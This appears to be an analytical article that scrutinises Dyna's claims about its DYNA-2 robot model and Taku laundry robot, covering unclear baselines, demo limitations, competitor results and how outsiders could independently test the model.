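Dyna gave no starting score for the 133% gain it credited to video prediction. The gain could be a rise from 30% to 70%, or from 6% to 14%. Since a percentage score can't exceed 100%, the starting score was at most 43%. The wording suggests that Dyna compared DYNA-2 with a version trained without video prediction, but the result appears in a list of advantages over DYNA-1, so the baseline might be DYNA-1 instead.

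### Taku and the robots at work

Dyna's most visible work since August is Taku, a semi-humanoid robot it previewed in October 2026. Taku has two arms on a folding body and four steerable wheels, so it can reach into a dryer or crouch to stock a low shelf. In an hour-long demonstration video, it took laundry from the washer to the shelf. *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Dyna described the video as autonomous and uncut.

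Taku loads and starts the laundry machines, folds the towels and sorts the stacks by size. If it fails to grasp something, it tries again without help. A system called Dyna-2.1 keeps track of what needs doing in the room and can interrupt the folding when a dryer finishes. DYNA-1 worked with a pair of fixed arms, so someone had to bring it the laundry and take it away. Taku is meant to do the whole job, which gives it more chances to get stuck.

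An uncut hour of video rules out edits that hide mistakes, but Dyna could have filmed several hours and released the best one. An hour is also too short to show how reliable the robot is. Suppose Taku needs help once every two hours on average, at random times. It would still have about a 60% chance of getting through an hour without help, but it would need help about eight times in a 16-hour day. Dyna has not published how often Taku needs help or how its speed compares with a person's.

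It is unclear how many customers use DYNA-2. Dyna told ABC News in October that businesses were already using its technology, but in its August announcement it had said the robots at work ran on DYNA-1. The company hasn't said how many of those robots it has switched to DYNA-2.

DYNA-1 has a longer record at work than DYNA-2, though heise online reported that its success rate of more than 99% came from internal tests. A DYNA-1 robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a laundromat in Sacramento, according to Aigazine's *Robot folds 200000 towels in 3 months at US laundromat*. That would be about 2,200 a day, or one every 26 seconds over a 16-hour day, whereas DYNA-1 took about 100 seconds per napkin in its 24-hour run in 2025. Either DYNA-1 had become much faster, the towels needed simpler folds, or more than one robot did the work.

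According to DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, the French competitor Gobano Robotics reported that its towel-folding robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a person's output. Both percentages are slightly better than DYNA-1's from April 2025. Dyna hasn't given comparable figures for DYNA-2.

Gobano's robot only picks white towels from a heap and folds them, so its result doesn't show that it could do Taku's job. But a laundry that mainly needs its towels folded may prefer the simpler machine. DYNA-2's advantage would have to come from learning other jobs quickly or from working in new places with little preparation, and Gobano's figures don't cover either.

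DeGeurin also points out that customers need to be confident that a robot works on its own. Neo, a home robot, can do laundry while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. Such a robot may still be useful, but the owner also has to pay for the operator. For Taku, a count of how often people step in during a normal week would be more informative than another uncut video.

### Beyond the model

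In an interview published by TMTPost, Jason Ma blamed robots' failure to reach customers on the whole system rather than a lack of legs or five-fingered hands. Hardware still sets limits, since even an excellent model can do little more than simple grasping with an arm that has only five degrees of freedom.

Ma also stresses observability, which means being able to see what the robot and its model did during the day, and whether programs on its computer were competing for resources. Suppose a robot starts dropping towels every afternoon. The model may be making worse decisions because sunlight falls on the table, or another program may be slowing the computer, so that each movement is based on an old camera image. More training could fix the first problem but not the second, and without good records an engineer might spend weeks retraining a model that works.

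The comparison between DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 is less decisive for a customer than it looks, because a better model on an unreliable robot can produce fewer acceptable towels than an older model on a robot that runs all day. Real deployments are valuable tests because they include all the faults of the model and the robot together. TMTPost's introduction to the interview describes deployment as the "only evaluation" of Dyna's work.

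Ma compares robots with self-driving cars, which performed well in demonstrations more than ten years before people could hail a Waymo in San Francisco. Ma thinks today's robots start with much better technology but still have to go through the same slow process of improvement in the real world. Ma said general-purpose robots will also need at least one or two more breakthroughs.

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an outside assessment of robots that predates DYNA-2, supports some of this caution. It found that robots were used commercially for simpler tasks, such as warehouse picking and delivery, where purpose-built systems already worked well. Working in a laundry room with moving people and several machines is harder.

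### How outsiders could check

Dyna ran nearly all the tests of DYNA-2 itself. It designed, ran and scored the prediction test on 39 robot tasks and the trials on 14 tasks after post-training, and it chose the evaluators for the comparison with DYNA-1, as *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* pointed out. No one outside the company appears to have published a test of DYNA-2 by early December 2026.

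The prediction test is the easiest to repeat because 27 of its tasks come from the public xdof ABC dataset, though users need permission to download the full set. Outsiders do work with the dataset. The developer of *YAM World Model*, a small video model on Hugging Face for the same type of robot arm, trained it with 39 of the recordings from a converted copy. The recordings made the model worse, and for single-arm tasks it began to predict better from shuffled actions than from the real ones.

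A laboratory could repeat Dyna's test without training on these recordings. It could train its own models on different amounts of public human video, have them predict the movements in the 27 tasks, and see whether the error falls with more video. To compare its errors with Dyna's, it would also need to know which recordings Dyna used and how Dyna scaled the movements. For example, measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a squared error by 10,000.

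Dyna's main claim about human video would be much stronger if another laboratory's models improved in the same way. But that result would not be evidence about DYNA-2's advantage over DYNA-1 or about DYNA-2's pass rate at a laundry.

If outsiders had DYNA-2's weights, they could check its prediction scores and then post-train the model on their own YAM arms. They would also need the exact test procedure. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the example of LeWorldModel, from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeWorldModel's paper and published code specified different ways to run the same test, and an independent developer found that the same weights scored 14% one way and 84% the other.

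Dyna could make its results easier to judge by publishing more data, even without releasing the model. The number of attempts would show how precise the 87% pass rate is. If it came from 39 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 85% to 89%. Results for each site would show whether DYNA-2 beat DYNA-1 everywhere or did extremely well in one place, and the pass rates behind the 1.55 figure would show whether either model was ready for customers.

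The most convincing test of DYNA-2 at work would compare it with DYNA-1 at ten laundries that Dyna hadn't prepared for. An outside group could install both models on the same robot at each site and switch between them at random, without telling the towel inspectors which one was running. The group would count accepted towels per hour and the number of times someone had to help the robot. If the two models were equally good, DYNA-2 would win at all ten sites only about once in a thousand such tests.
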